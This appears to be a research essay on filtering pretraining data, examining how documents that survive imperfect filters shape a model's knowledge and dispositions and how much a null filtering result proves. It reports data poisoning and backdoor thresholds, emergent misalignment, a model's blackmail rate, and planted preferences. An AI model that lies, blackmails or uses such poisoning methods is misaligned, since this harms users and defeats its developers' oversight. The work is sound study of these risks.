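The rate of unsafe outputs levelled off as the share of unsafe images grew, and nearly doubling the share from 5% to 9.6% added less than a percentage point. The rate depended on the share rather than the count. The same 96,000 unsafe images produced 20.6% unsafe outputs in a large collection and 26.2% in a small one, while an eightfold difference in count at the same share made no significant difference. The number of times the model trained on unsafe images didn't explain the rate either, since it stayed about the same when Friedrich and colleagues trained a model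 with a 0.6% share for twice as long.

A filter with 98% recall would cut the share of unsafe images in the unmodified collection from 1.2% to about 0.02%. On this curve, unsafe outputs should then fall almost to the level of a collection with no unsafe images.

That level is still 16.6%, and surviving images don't explain it. Friedrich and colleagues removed every image that any of four classifiers had flagged, and 13.6% of the model's outputs were still unsafe. They suspect that the model builds unsafe pictures out of harmless parts. The 31% that remained in Tice and colleagues' experiment could similarly come from ordinary stories about people.

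These image models trained on each image in the smaller collection about 25 times, while a language model usually trains on a document once, and that difference could matter here. Also, the share of unsafe images in training affected how many unsafe pictures the models produced only when the prompts were written to provoke them. With harmless prompts, about 1% of the pictures were unsafe whatever the share in training.

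## What happened when models were trained on imperfectly filtered data?

Researchers know more about how surviving documents affect knowledge and skills than about how they affect dispositions. Several teams have filtered a language or a subject out of pretraining data, leaving a known or estimated share behind, and measured what the model still learned. The results conflict. In one experiment, filtering lost much of its effect when just a few documents got past the filter. In another, the filter probably missed tens of thousands of documents, yet the model did no better than guessing on one test of the subject.

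### Stray foreign text in English corpora

The earliest evidence came from models trained on English text, which unexpectedly handled other languages well. Some researchers concluded that language ability carries over to languages a model has never seen. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, looked for a simpler cause in the data. They ran a language classifier over common English corpora, including those used to train the early language models BERT, RoBERTa and T5, and estimated that each contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of other languages, always less than 1% of the text. T5's developers had used a classifier to remove everything but English, but 0.22% of their corpus was still in other languages.

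The models seem to have learned a good deal from the leftover foreign text. On a test of labeling words as nouns, verbs and so on, T5 beat a deliberately multilingual model in German and Portuguese. RoBERTa did better in languages that had more text in its corpus, with a rank correlation of 0.6 to 0.7. RoBERTa also did much better on the test than T5, even though T5's corpus contained more foreign tokens in total. Foreign text made up a larger share of RoBERTa's training data, at 0.78%, so share predicted performance better than amount did. The comparison isn't clean, because T5 also replaced many unfamiliar characters with a placeholder.

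Blevins and Zettlemoyer did not train a model on properly cleaned text, so they showed only a correlation. They doubted that anyone could clean a corpus that well, because the cleaning would rely on the same error-prone classifiers.

A year later, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, ran a filtering experiment on translation. They studied PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, which could translate although its developers had not deliberately given it translation examples. About 0.34% of the passages in its training corpus happened to contain a sentence along with its translation, which added up to more than 30 million sentence pairs in 44 languages.

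They then trained small versions of PaLM without the detected pairs. At 1 billion parameters, removing the pairs lowered the quality of translation into English from languages such as French and German by 7.4 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap with human translations. At 8 billion parameters, the loss was only 2 to 3 points.

The detector looked for whole translated sentences, so translated words and phrases stayed in the corpus, along with ordinary French and English. Filtering had less effect on the larger model, which may have learned more from the missed translations or needed translations less. If the effect kept shrinking with size, the same experiment on the full PaLM would give a null result, even though the sentence pairs clearly helped the small model.

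### Spanish stories with a fixed miss rate

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, avoided the uncertainty about misses by building a corpus in which they knew the language of every document. They had Claude translate every story in a collection of simple English children's stories into Spanish. Spanish, the language to be filtered out, made up 718 million of the 1.2 billion tokens. They trained 64-million-parameter models on all the English and a chosen percentage of the Spanish, as if a filter had missed that percentage. They then measured the models' loss on unseen Spanish stories. A higher loss means the model predicts the text less well.

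Loss on Spanish was high with a perfect filter but fell quickly once even a small share of the Spanish stories got through. The test is demanding because a filter with 99% recall still leaves 7 million Spanish tokens, about 1.5% of the training data.

Shilov and colleagues measure how much the missed text teaches a model with a quantity called leakage:

leakage = target tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / target tokens that the labels missed

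To find the top number in the leakage ratio, the researchers trained ordinary models on all the English plus increasing amounts of Spanish, which gave them a curve relating Spanish tokens to Spanish loss. They could then look up any other model's Spanish loss on the curve and read off the equivalent number of tokens. Leakage under filtering is always 1, because a filtered model is itself an ordinary model trained on the Spanish tokens the filter missed.

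Their alternative, selective gradient masking, keeps the target documents in the corpus but confines what they teach to a small part of the model:

1. In every layer, the researchers reserve a few parameters for Spanish. In the 64-million-parameter model, these belonged to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units.
2. When the model trains on a story labeled as Spanish, the update changes only the reserved parameters.
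3. When it trains on a story that is certainly English, the researchers switch the reserved parameters off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
4. Stories without a reliable label, including any Spanish that the labels missed, train the whole model in the usual way.
5. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

The missed Spanish stories mostly don't teach Spanish to the rest of the model, even though nothing restricts their updates. The reserved parameters learn to handle Spanish from the labeled stories, and after that an unlabeled Spanish story mainly changes those same parameters. Shilov and colleagues checked this by measuring how strongly Spanish and English text updated each part of the model.

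When the labels missed 20% of the Spanish, the model trained on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens but learned only as much as an ordinary model would from about 965,000, a leakage of 0.0067. A filter would have to remove 99.87% of the Spanish to leave only that many tokens.

In this model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when the labels missed at most 40% of the Spanish. At those rates, the 10,000 documents that a 98% filter misses in the example corpus would have about the same effect as 50 to 200 documents, fewer than the 250 that planted a backdoor.

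That extrapolation favors the method. The missed stories were a random sample of the Spanish stories, so they closely resembled the labeled ones. Real filters miss the documents that look least like their targets, and what the model learns from those documents may not end up in the reserved parameters at all. Spanish also made up more than half of the corpus, so the model saw far more labeled examples than it would for a rare subject.

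Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues expect filtering, by contrast, to need ever better classifiers as models grow, based on the poisoning results of Souly and colleagues. But the largest model in the leakage test was still tiny by current standards.

### Biology in Wikipedia

A more natural test used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Biology articles were the target and made up 3.7% of the tokens. Wikipedia's topic classifier assigned each article one main subject, so biology inside a medical or chemical article was not labeled as biology. A weak filter removed only the articles labeled as biology, while a strict one also removed those labeled as medicine, chemistry, or earth and environment.

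The table shows how much less computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict each kind of article as well as the filtered model does. A penalty of 95% means it would need only 5% as much. A negative penalty means the filtered model did better, because the researchers had replaced the removed articles with others.

| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective gradient masking |
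|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Other subjects | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The weak filter worked well here, although it left the biology in neighboring articles untouched. Removing those articles too raised the biology penalty by only one point and greatly hurt performance on the neighboring subjects. The weakly filtered model needed further training on 85 million tokens of biology to predict biology articles as well as the unfiltered model. That is more than half of the roughly 137 million tokens the filter had removed.

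Shilov and colleagues suspect that their setup makes filtering look more effective than it is. They note that loss is only a proxy for real ability, and they expect frontier models to learn more from the few examples that get past the filter. That is plausible, but they can't test it with a model of 254 million parameters.

### A filter that worked despite its misses

In the clearest case, O'Brien and colleagues filtered out weapons-related biology, and the documents that survived did not restore what the filter had removed. By a rough estimate, 80,000 of about 4 million target documents got through. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, a much more realistic scale than that of experiments on children's stories.

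The researchers tested the models on WMDP, a multiple-choice exam on weapons-related knowledge. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, so much of the exam does not measure knowledge. So they dropped 405 questions that three other language models had answered correctly without seeing the question. They also made a version in which the model never sees the answer options together and is scored on which answer it assigns the highest probability. For comparison, the last row of the table repeats the result of Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, who used questions from the same exam.

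| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Advantage over guessing removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All multiple-choice questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 46% |
| Without the 405 guessable questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 47% |
| Answer options not shown | 36.3% | 24.4% | all of it |
| Multiple choice, Chen and colleagues | 33.7% | 30.8% | 33% |

The same filter removed about half of the model's advantage on multiple-choice questions and all of it on another format. A model that is somewhat familiar with biology can rule out answer options that sound wrong without knowing the facts in question. O'Brien and colleagues also trained filtered models on biology documents that they had deliberately filled with errors, hoping to lower the scores further, but the scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to use hints in the answer options.

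This also makes Anthropic's result harder to interpret. The drop is well above the reported uncertainty of 0.4 points on each score, but the remaining advantage could come from documents the filter missed. It could equally come from the ordinary chemistry and biology that Chen and colleagues deliberately kept, together with some skill at multiple-choice tests.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried the less strict version of their filter in one or both stages of training. Letting somewhat more documents through made little difference. With the options hidden, the four filtered models scored between 24.4% and 26.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

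The researchers then tried to teach the removed knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models on 24,453 relevant papers, going through them twice over 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted relearning it throughout, more than ten times as long as models whose developers had tried to remove the knowledge after pretraining. If concentrated training on this many papers could not undo the filtering, the sparse documents that the filter missed seem unlikely to have had much effect.

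That inference is open to doubt because the fine-tuning used a learning rate one-fifteenth of the highest pretraining rate, and Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that models learn a subject less well after pretraining than during it. The exam scores are better evidence because the filtered models had trained on the surviving documents throughout pretraining.

The unfiltered model had not learned much from about 4 million relevant documents. It scored only 11 points above guessing when it could not see the answer options. It was evidently far from saturation, so cutting the documents to a fiftieth could easily have had a measurable effect.

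### Medicine, and the effect of model size

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They report a slowdown, which is how many times less computing power an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss as the filtered one. For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30 when they removed whole documents and more than 7,000 when they hid individual medical tokens. With either method, this model scored near chance on two medical exams.

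Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models. At first this seems to contradict the fixed-count hypothesis, because the corpora grew with the models. The filters missed about thirty times as many medical tokens in the largest model's corpus as in the smallest's, which should have been more than enough for the largest model to learn from.

But the slowdown is a comparison with a model that also improves. Suppose that loss falls as a power of computing power *C*, as a × C^(−b) for the unfiltered models and a′ × C^(−b′) for the filtered ones. Then

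slowdown = (a′/a)^(1/b) × C^(1 − b′/b)

Rathi and Radford found that medical loss fell more slowly with scale in the filtered models, so b′ is smaller than b and the slowdown grows with *C*. The filtered models still learned more medicine as they grew, but they fell further behind the unfiltered models.

The formula also shows that a modest increase in loss can correspond to a large slowdown. If b were 0.1, a 40% higher loss would mean a roughly 30-fold slowdown. The 7,000-fold figure probably involves some extrapolation, because it lies beyond the range of computing power tested. Computing power grows roughly with the square of model size here, so the largest model used only about 900 times as much as the smallest.

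Rathi and Radford tested the effect of labeling errors by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, but further increases mattered less and less. Shilov and colleagues also found that the first missed documents did the most harm when they filtered out Spanish text.

Rathi and Radford found that lowering the filter's threshold could compensate for its errors. Larger models could still learn the other subjects from the remaining text, though filtering this aggressively made the models worse at everything. They also warn that the trend with size might reverse, because very capable models could learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses, and they call for tests beyond 7 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models show no sign of a reversal, but they are just below that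 size.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi used their widest medical filter, which had 99% recall. They counted how many tokens of medical papers it took to bring a filtered model's loss on such papers back to the unfiltered model's. For a 1-billion-parameter model, 100,000 tokens were enough, or about 80 web documents of average length.

Glarou and Jaggi tried to make the filter's effect last longer. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, they took one step that made a sample of the removed medical documents less probable. The billion-parameter model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, twenty times as many as without the added steps.

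The extra training steps help with missed documents only indirectly. A document that the classifier misses stays in ordinary pretraining, where the model still learns medicine from it, and never appears in the sample that the model trains against. The extra steps can offset this only if their effect spreads to medical text in general. Some of it does, since loss rose on medical papers and exam questions outside the sample. But Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the quality of their classifier, so their results don't show how many missed documents the method can offset. The same classifier also chose some of their test documents, so the test could leave out the same kinds of medical text that the classifier misses.

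### Why the results differ

The number of surviving tokens does not explain which filters worked. The table compares three cases, with rough estimates for medicine and biology. The medical share is calculated from the 20% of tokens that the filter removed, 45% of which were medical.

| Target | Share of corpus before filtering | Surviving tokens | Share after filtering | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
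| Spanish, 99% recall | 61% | 7 million | 1.5% | Spanish loss fell quickly with the first misses |
| Medicine, 1 billion parameters | about 9% | about 20 million | about 0.1% | Loss stayed higher, but 100,000 tokens closed the gap |
| Weapons-related biology, 6.9 billion parameters | about 1% | about 100 million | about 0.02% | No better than guessing without answer options |

The biology filter worked best even though it left the most target text. The results track the surviving target text's share of the corpus better than its total amount, as they did for foreign text in RoBERTa and T5. Three cases can't establish this, because the targets also differ in how much text a model needs to learn them.

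Spanish is unusually easy to learn from the documents a filter misses, because every Spanish story contains the same common words and grammar. Facts about a particular virus may each appear in only a handful of documents. If a filter with 98% recall misses documents at random, a fact stated in five documents has about a 90% chance of being removed entirely, while a fact stated in a thousand documents still appears in about 20. Filtering with the same recall can therefore remove specialist knowledge and leave common knowledge almost intact.

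The effect of filtering also depends on what a model can learn from the other text. English stories teach a model almost nothing about Spanish vocabulary, so nearly everything it knows about Spanish comes from the Spanish that survived the filter. PaLM, however, probably learned to translate mostly from other text. A model that has read a great deal of French and English may need few translations to connect them. If so, filtering out translated sentence pairs has less effect as the model gets better at both languages.

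The choice of measurement could account for much of the remaining disagreement. Average loss over Spanish stories or medical papers counts every token, including common words, standard phrases and layout, and a model can improve on all of these after training on a few pages. Answering an exam question requires a specific fact, so a few surviving documents can lower the loss noticeably while leaving the exam score at chance.

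Shilov and colleagues checked whether a few badly predicted tokens explained the higher average loss on biology content in Wikipedia, and found that loss had risen across many tokens. In their own filtering experiments, Marosi and Antal scored models only on tokens that require the skill in question, so that general fluency is not mistaken for knowledge of the subject.

Relearning tests have the same problem, and their results also depend on the details of the fine-tuning. Glarou and Jaggi gave the attacker whichever learning rate worked fastest, and filtered models of 224 million parameters caught up on medical papers after 120,000 tokens. The Wikipedia model of similar size needed 85 million tokens of biology, about 700 times as many, though both studies measured loss. A filtered model's resistance to fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of how much it learned from surviving documents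 unless the tests also match.

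## Can a null result rule out a data source?

Filters that miss documents have had very different effects. O'Brien and colleagues kept a model from learning weapons-related biology even though their filter probably missed tens of thousands of documents, but Shilov and colleagues' small models learned Spanish from the small share of stories that escaped filtering. A null result rules out a data source only if too few documents survive to produce the behavior, and researchers usually don't know how many documents the behavior requires.

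### What the experiment compares

Let f(n) be how often a model shows the behavior after training on n target documents, while the rest of the corpus stays the same. If the corpus holds D target documents and the filter has recall r, the filtered model trains on S = (1 − r) × D of them. The experiment then measures

measured difference = f(D) − f(S)

The influence of the source is the difference from a model that trained on no target documents at all:

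influence = f(D) − f(0) = [f(D) − f(S)] + [f(S) − f(0)]

A null result means f(D) − f(S) is close to zero. It gives no information about f(S) − f(0), the effect of the surviving documents alone, because nobody trained a model without them. To conclude that the source has no influence, researchers have to assume that this effect is also close to zero. With a perfect filter, S is zero and they don't need the assumption.

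### Four causes of a null result

Suppose a model lies in 40% of test conversations after training on a corpus that includes 500,000 stories about lying machines. A filter with 98% recall would leave 10,000 of those stories. The corpus also contains another possible source of lying, such as novels about human liars. The table uses invented numbers to show four situations in which filtering changes little or nothing.

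| Why the rate barely moves | All 500,000 stories | 10,000 stories | No stories | All stories, other source removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stories have no influence | 40% | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| The surviving stories are enough | 40% | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| The influence is too small to detect | 40% | 37% | 37% | 8% |
| The other source is enough by itself | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

A filtering experiment supplies only the rates for 500,000 and 10,000 stories, which are nearly the same in every row.

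The surviving stories can hide an influence even if the curve has not completely levelled off. If the model lied 39% of the time after 10,000 stories, few experiments would detect the missing percentage point.

How small an effect researchers can detect depends on how much chance affects training. Two models that train on the same data with different random seeds will behave somewhat differently. If *s* is the standard deviation between such models, and researchers train *n* models per condition, the smallest effect they will detect four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level is about

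smallest reliable effect = 4 × s / √n

With one run per condition and a standard deviation of 3 points, the smallest effect a comparison can reliably detect is 12 points. Nobody has measured the standard deviation for the misalignment test of Tice and colleagues, so it is hard to say which effects their design could have missed.

Chance can easily hide a small effect. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), researchers removed single examples from the training data of a small neural network and retrained it. Chance variation hid the effect of each removal in individual models, but slight differences appeared when they averaged over many runs. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey of methods for tracing a model's behavior to its data, estimates that halving the uncertainty of such an average takes about four times as many models.

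*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) provides some reassuring evidence about pretraining. Across fifty runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes, the models developed in much the same way apart from a few outliers. But the largest had 410 million parameters, a seventeenth as many as the models of Tice and colleagues, and the study measured abilities and internal representations rather than dispositions. The backdoored agents of Hu and colleagues varied far more from seed to seed.

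An experiment also cannot detect a reduction in a behavior that the unfiltered model barely shows. This is a risk with emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication in which only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned consistently across seeds. A filtering experiment on one of the other ten would probably give a null result whatever the filter removed.

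Statisticians warn against reading a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) point out in *Replication of null results* that researchers can nearly always get such a result by keeping the sample small enough, and many filtering experiments train only one model per condition. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that a conventional significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it. Among other methods, he recommends equivalence tests, which can show that a difference is smaller than a chosen margin.

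Such tests would account for chance variation but not for surviving documents. Even if a thousand runs per condition showed that f(D) and f(S) differ by less than a point, f(S) − f(0) would still be unknown.

The remaining cause is other text that teaches the same behavior. *Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) illustrates this with a curve fitted to a handful of points. Deleting a point that has two close neighbors and refitting does not change the curve. The point therefore seems to have had no influence on a prediction right next to it, although the three points together determined that prediction.

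In a text corpus, the neighbors may look nothing like the target documents. Bouaziz and colleagues trained a model to give chosen responses to particular prompts, though neither the prompts nor the responses appeared in the training text. Souly and colleagues take this as a sign that defenders cannot rely on filtering alone to rule out backdoors.

### How much a null result should change a belief

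Whether a null result is informative depends on the threshold, the number of target documents at which the behavior appears in full. In the example corpus, a filter with 98% recall leaves 10,000 of the 500,000 target documents. If the threshold is 250 documents, the experiment is certain to give a null result whether or not the source matters, so the result carries no information. If the threshold is 100,000, the remaining documents are only a tenth of that number. The behavior should then weaken sharply or disappear if the source matters, so a null result is strong evidence that it does not.

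Researchers rarely know the threshold, but they can estimate how much evidence a null result provides by assigning probabilities to a range of possible thresholds. Suppose a researcher gives a 50% probability to the claim that the source matters. If it does, the researcher believes the threshold is between 100 and 500,000 documents, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a threshold between 100 and 1,000 is as likely as one between 1,000 and 10,000. For simplicity, suppose also that the behavior appears in full once the threshold is reached and not at all below it, with no chance variation.

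1. If the source does not matter, a null result is certain.
2. If the source matters, the experiment gives a null result only when the threshold is at or below the number of survivors. On the logarithmic scale, the chance of this is log(S/100) / log(500,000/100). With 10,000 survivors, this is 2/3.70, or 54%.
3. The probability that the source matters and the result is null is 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.27. The probability that it does not matter and the result is null is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
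4. After a null result, the probability that the source matters is therefore 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.5), or about 35%.

At 99.95% recall, only 250 documents survive. The chance in step 2 falls to 0.40/3.70, or 11%, and the same arithmetic then gives 0.054 / (0.054 + 0.5), or about 10%. The table adds some recall values in between.

| Recall | Survivors | Chance of a null result if the source matters | Belief after a null result |
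|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50,000 | 73% | 42% |
| 98% | 10,000 | 54% | 35% |
| 99% | 5,000 | 46% | 31% |
| 99.8% | 1,000 | 27% | 21% |
| 99.95% | 250 | 11% | 10% |

The conclusion also depends on the starting belief. A researcher who was 90% sure that the source mattered would still be 83% sure after a null result at 98% recall, and 49% sure after one at 99.95%.

Medical researchers have a convention for interpreting null results with the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the observed result if there is an effect divided by its probability if there is none. A Bayes factor near 1 is absence of evidence, and one below 1/3 is evidence of absence. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* applies this convention to fertility trials that found no benefit. In the example, the Bayes factor is the chance from step 2. It is 0.54 at 98% recall,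 which falls short of evidence of absence, and 0.11 at 99.95%, which qualifies. The filter would need a recall of about 99.7% to reach 1/3.

These results depend heavily on the assumed spread of thresholds, which is a guess. The lower end comes from the backdoor that failed at 100 documents, and the upper end is the number of target documents in the corpus. If the researcher instead spread the probability evenly over the numbers themselves, only 2% would lie at or below 10,000 documents, and a null result at 98% recall would cut the researcher's belief from 50% to 2%. But that spread makes a threshold between 400,000 and 500,000 about a hundred times as likely as one between 100 and 1,000, which is hard to defend given the poisoning experiments.

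Chance variation makes null results less informative, especially with a good filter. Suppose the experiment misses a real difference 20% of the time and reports a false one 5% of the time. After a null result, the probability that the source causes the behavior is then 40% at 98% recall, compared with 35% without chance variation. At 99.95% recall, it is 23% instead of 10%. A researcher with an excellent filter and only one run per condition may therefore have wasted much of the effort that went into the filter.

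### Would filtering help, and did the source cause the behavior?

A null result is direct evidence about whether filtering at this recall would change the model. A developer deciding whether to use the filter needs to know only that, not whether the filter had no effect because the source was harmless or because too many documents got through. The main worry here is chance variation.

The finding does not apply to a better filter. If the threshold is 1,000 documents, a filter with 98% recall does not change the behavior in the example corpus, while one with 99.9% recall leaves 500 documents and removes the behavior.

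Whether the source caused the behavior is a separate question, which depends on f(D) − f(0). The answer matters to anyone deciding whether to build a better filter, or whether people should keep essays about deceptive AI off the public web. A null result may do little to settle this question.

Tice and colleagues' filter did not prevent emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports this as a negative result for prevention at the pretraining stage, which is fair if the question is whether the filter worked. But the result does not show that text about AI plays no part in emergent misalignment. The documents that survived the filter could have been enough to produce it, or text about human wrongdoing could have taught the model the same thing.

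If two sources are each enough to produce a behavior, it is unclear what it would mean for one of them to be the cause. Suppose a model lies 5% of the time when trained on neither stories about machines nor novels about people, and 40% of the time when trained on either or both. Removing only the stories leaves the rate at 40%, so they are sufficient for the higher rate but not necessary. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* makes this distinction and notes that most methods for tracing influence test whether data is necessary. Filtering experiments also test whether data is necessary.

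The survey also covers the Shapley value, a method from game theory that divides credit among the sources. It averages the effect of adding a source over every order in which the sources could be added. The stories raise lying by 35 points if they are added first and by nothing if they are added after the novels, so they get credit for 17.5 points, and the novels get the other 17.5. By this measure the stories account for half of the increase, yet even a perfect filter for them would give a null result.

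A developer can also fix a behavior without finding its cause. Kutasov and colleagues cut a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about well-behaved AIs. This remedy works whether the model learned blackmail from science fiction, crime reports or both.

### What a positive result leaves open

When filtering does change the behavior, missed documents matter less, because they can only shrink the measured difference. This assumes that extra target documents never reduce a behavior, and Tice and colleagues' results cast some doubt on that.

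The larger difficulty is that the filter also removes and replaces other text. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) made a much stricter comparison for a single training example, using pairs of models that were bit-for-bit identical until step 199, when one of the two received a different example. The rest of training was deterministic, so any later difference came from that example. A filtering experiment cannot be nearly as strict, because removing 9% of a corpus and refilling it changes nearly every batch, and with it the course of the whole run.

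Tice and colleagues' filter also removed neutral discussion of AI, and refilling the corpus meant repeating some of the remaining documents. O'Brien and colleagues had pretrained the unfiltered model for their own study, so the comparison assumes that the two pretraining runs were otherwise the same.

General damage to the model probably doesn't explain the drop in misaligned choices. After post-training, the filtered model averaged 48% on seven tests of ability and the unfiltered one 49%. The largest gap was on a test of handling the letters within words, where the filtered model scored 28% and the unfiltered one 33%. The loss of neutral text about AI is harder to rule out as an explanation, because ordinary ability tests would hardly detect its effects.

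### Are null results worthless until recall is near perfect?

Some researchers would argue, with good reason, that a null result at 98% recall means almost nothing. The poisoning experiments suggest that a few hundred documents can be enough to produce a behavior, and the published recall figures are probably too high. If a filter's reported recall is 98% but its true recall is 90%, a null result in the example lowers the belief only from 50% to 42%.

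Surviving documents are not always enough to produce the full effect, because the imperfect filters of O'Brien and colleagues and of Tice and colleagues both changed their models. A null result from an imperfect filter is therefore some evidence that the source does not matter, and how much depends on the behavior. For a rare fact or a widely contradicted disposition, a null result at 98% recall might be strong evidence, but for a behavior that nothing else in the corpus contradicts, it is almost no evidence.

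A filter also doesn't have to catch every document. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) sets a more reasonable standard. The researchers wanted to pass a trait, such as a fondness for some animal, from one model to another through text that never names the animal. They removed text containing words from a fixed list, then had a language model look for references the list had missed. The filtered text still differed slightly from the control models' text, so they claimed only that the filter had reduced references to the animal to the control level within a stated margin, not that it had removed them all. A pretraining filter could meet the same standard if too few documents survived for a model to learn the behavior from them, but judging this again requires some idea of the threshold.

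### Is the worry borrowed from backdoors?

The opposite objection is that the fixed-count hypothesis comes from simple backdoors and has little to do with natural text. Real stories about AI do not share a rare trigger, and plenty of other text contradicts them, so cutting them by 98% should reduce the behavior sharply. The hypothesis also seems to make claims about data sources impossible to refute, because whenever a filter fails to change a behavior, someone who blames the stories can reply that the few remaining ones were enough.

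The point about natural text is a good reason to expect higher thresholds for dispositions, and the Bayesian calculation can take this into account. A researcher who is certain that the threshold is above 10,000 documents should treat a null result at 98% recall as a refutation, but the evidence does not justify that certainty. Graf and colleagues planted a company preference that had no trigger and plenty of competing text. In their largest model, before fine-tuning, the preference barely weakened with 90% less planted text. Very low thresholds may be unlikely for a disposition, but nobody has run the pretraining experiment that would exclude them.

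The claim that a data source causes a behavior can remain testable even when one experiment cannot settle it. "These stories cause lying" is vague, but "these stories cause lying, and 10,000 of them are too few" is a definite prediction, and a null result at 98% recall refutes it. Someone who still blames the stories has to assume a lower threshold. In the example, a null result at 98% recall leaves only thresholds between 100 and 10,000 documents, and one at 99.95% leaves only those between 100 and 250. Each null result rules out some thresholds that were previously possible, which is why the belief falls from 50% to 35% and then to 10%. At 99.98% recall, only 100 documents survive, so a null result would leave no possible threshold in the example.

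Researchers would struggle even to verify recall that high, so the claim is hard to test in practice. That difficulty is not evidence that the threshold is high. Showing that the stories aren't a source of the behavior is also hard, since a simple filter that doesn't change the behavior is only weak evidence of that.

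## Which additional tests would make a null result informative?

After a null result, researchers know how a model behaves when trained on all the target documents and when trained on only those the filter missed. In the example corpus, 500,000 of the 500 million documents are targets, and a filter with 98% recall misses 10,000 of them. Researchers still don't know how the model would behave with far fewer. Most useful follow-up tests try to find out, either by training on other numbers of target documents or by starting from a corpus that never contained many.

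### Adding known documents

After a null result, it doesn't help to add known target documents to the filtered corpus as a control, as many as the filter probably missed, and check whether the behavior returns, because the behavior never went away. If going from 10,000 to 20,000 stories about lying machines changes nothing, the stories may have no influence, or 10,000 may already have been enough to produce the behavior.

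The control therefore needs a corpus that doesn't produce the behavior. Researchers would filter more strictly until the model stops lying, then add 10,000 stories. If the model lies again, 10,000 stories are enough to cause lying, and the original null result was no evidence against the stories as a cause. If it doesn't, the strict filter probably removed something else that mattered, such as neutral writing about AI.

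The added documents also need a comparison group. Banaei and colleagues, who swapped thousands of documents into a model's midtraining data, kept a matched partner for each one out of training. They also tested 13 scientific papers that the model had never trained on against a bad comparison group, forum posts. In more than 99.9% of trials, the test wrongly flagged the papers as training data, because the model had improved on scientific papers in general. For a disposition, the comparison group would be stories with the same settings but a machine that behaves unremarkably.

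In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) built such groups to study trust in people. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-32B on documents about how people use chatbots. Each document had four versions that differed only in the users' motive. For example, a researcher's literature review might serve the public in one version and mislead funders in another. In a game where players send money that the recipient can return, models trained on the exploitative version sent strangers less than models trained on the helpful one. The models' beliefs about users shifted even when exploitative documents made up only 1% of the training tokens. But these results come from fine-tuning rather than pretraining, and only one document in 50,000 in the example corpus is a survivor.

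Tice and colleagues came closest to the relevant test in pretraining, but none of their main models was trained on a filtered corpus with a few thousand added documents about misbehaving AIs.

### Returning removed documents in steps

Researchers can estimate the dose-response curve by returning removed documents in increasing numbers, say 0, 250, 2,500 and 25,000, and training a model at each dose. The true doses are higher than these numbers because the documents that survived the filter are still in the corpus.

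| Documents returned | Total after a 98% filter | Total after a 99.95% filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 250 |
| 250 | 10,250 | 500 |
| 2,500 | 12,500 | 2,750 |
| 25,000 | 35,000 | 25,250 |

After the 98% filter, three of the four models train on nearly the same number of target stories. With a 99.95% filter, the same steps cover a hundredfold range. A flat curve over that range would mean that either the stories have no influence or fewer than 250 are enough.

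For a disposition, the nearest thing to such a curve comes from fine-tuning. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* trained models on random subsets of 5,900 examples of harmful advice. Models trained on 1% of the set (59 examples) barely became misaligned, while those trained on 5% (295 examples) became slightly more misaligned than models trained on the whole set. A filter that removed a random 95% of the bad advice would therefore have given a null result, even though the advice was the entire cause. Shorter training explains some of the weak effect at 1%, because repeating the 59 most influential examples until training was as long as usual recovered most of the misalignment. The models saw no other data during fine-tuning, so a pretraining curve could look quite different.

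### Training at several filter thresholds

In a threshold sweep, researchers train one model at each of several filter settings, plot the behavior against the estimated number of surviving documents, and extrapolate the curve to zero. O'Brien and colleagues compared stricter and looser filters for biology, but Tice and colleagues used a single filter for writing about AI.

The extrapolation fails in exactly the case that matters. The earlier formula for a behavior that no other text contradicts, with resistance set at 200 documents, is

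share = n / (n + 200)

With 50,000, 10,000 and 1,000 surviving documents, the behavior appears 99.6%, 98% and 83% of the time. A straight line through the last two points reaches 82% at zero survivors, where the true rate is 0%. A researcher who knew the formula could solve for the resistance, but a measurement error of three percentage points at 10,000 survivors would allow any value from zero to about 500. Only the strictest filter setting gives much information about the low end of the curve, so the budget should go to testing that setting.

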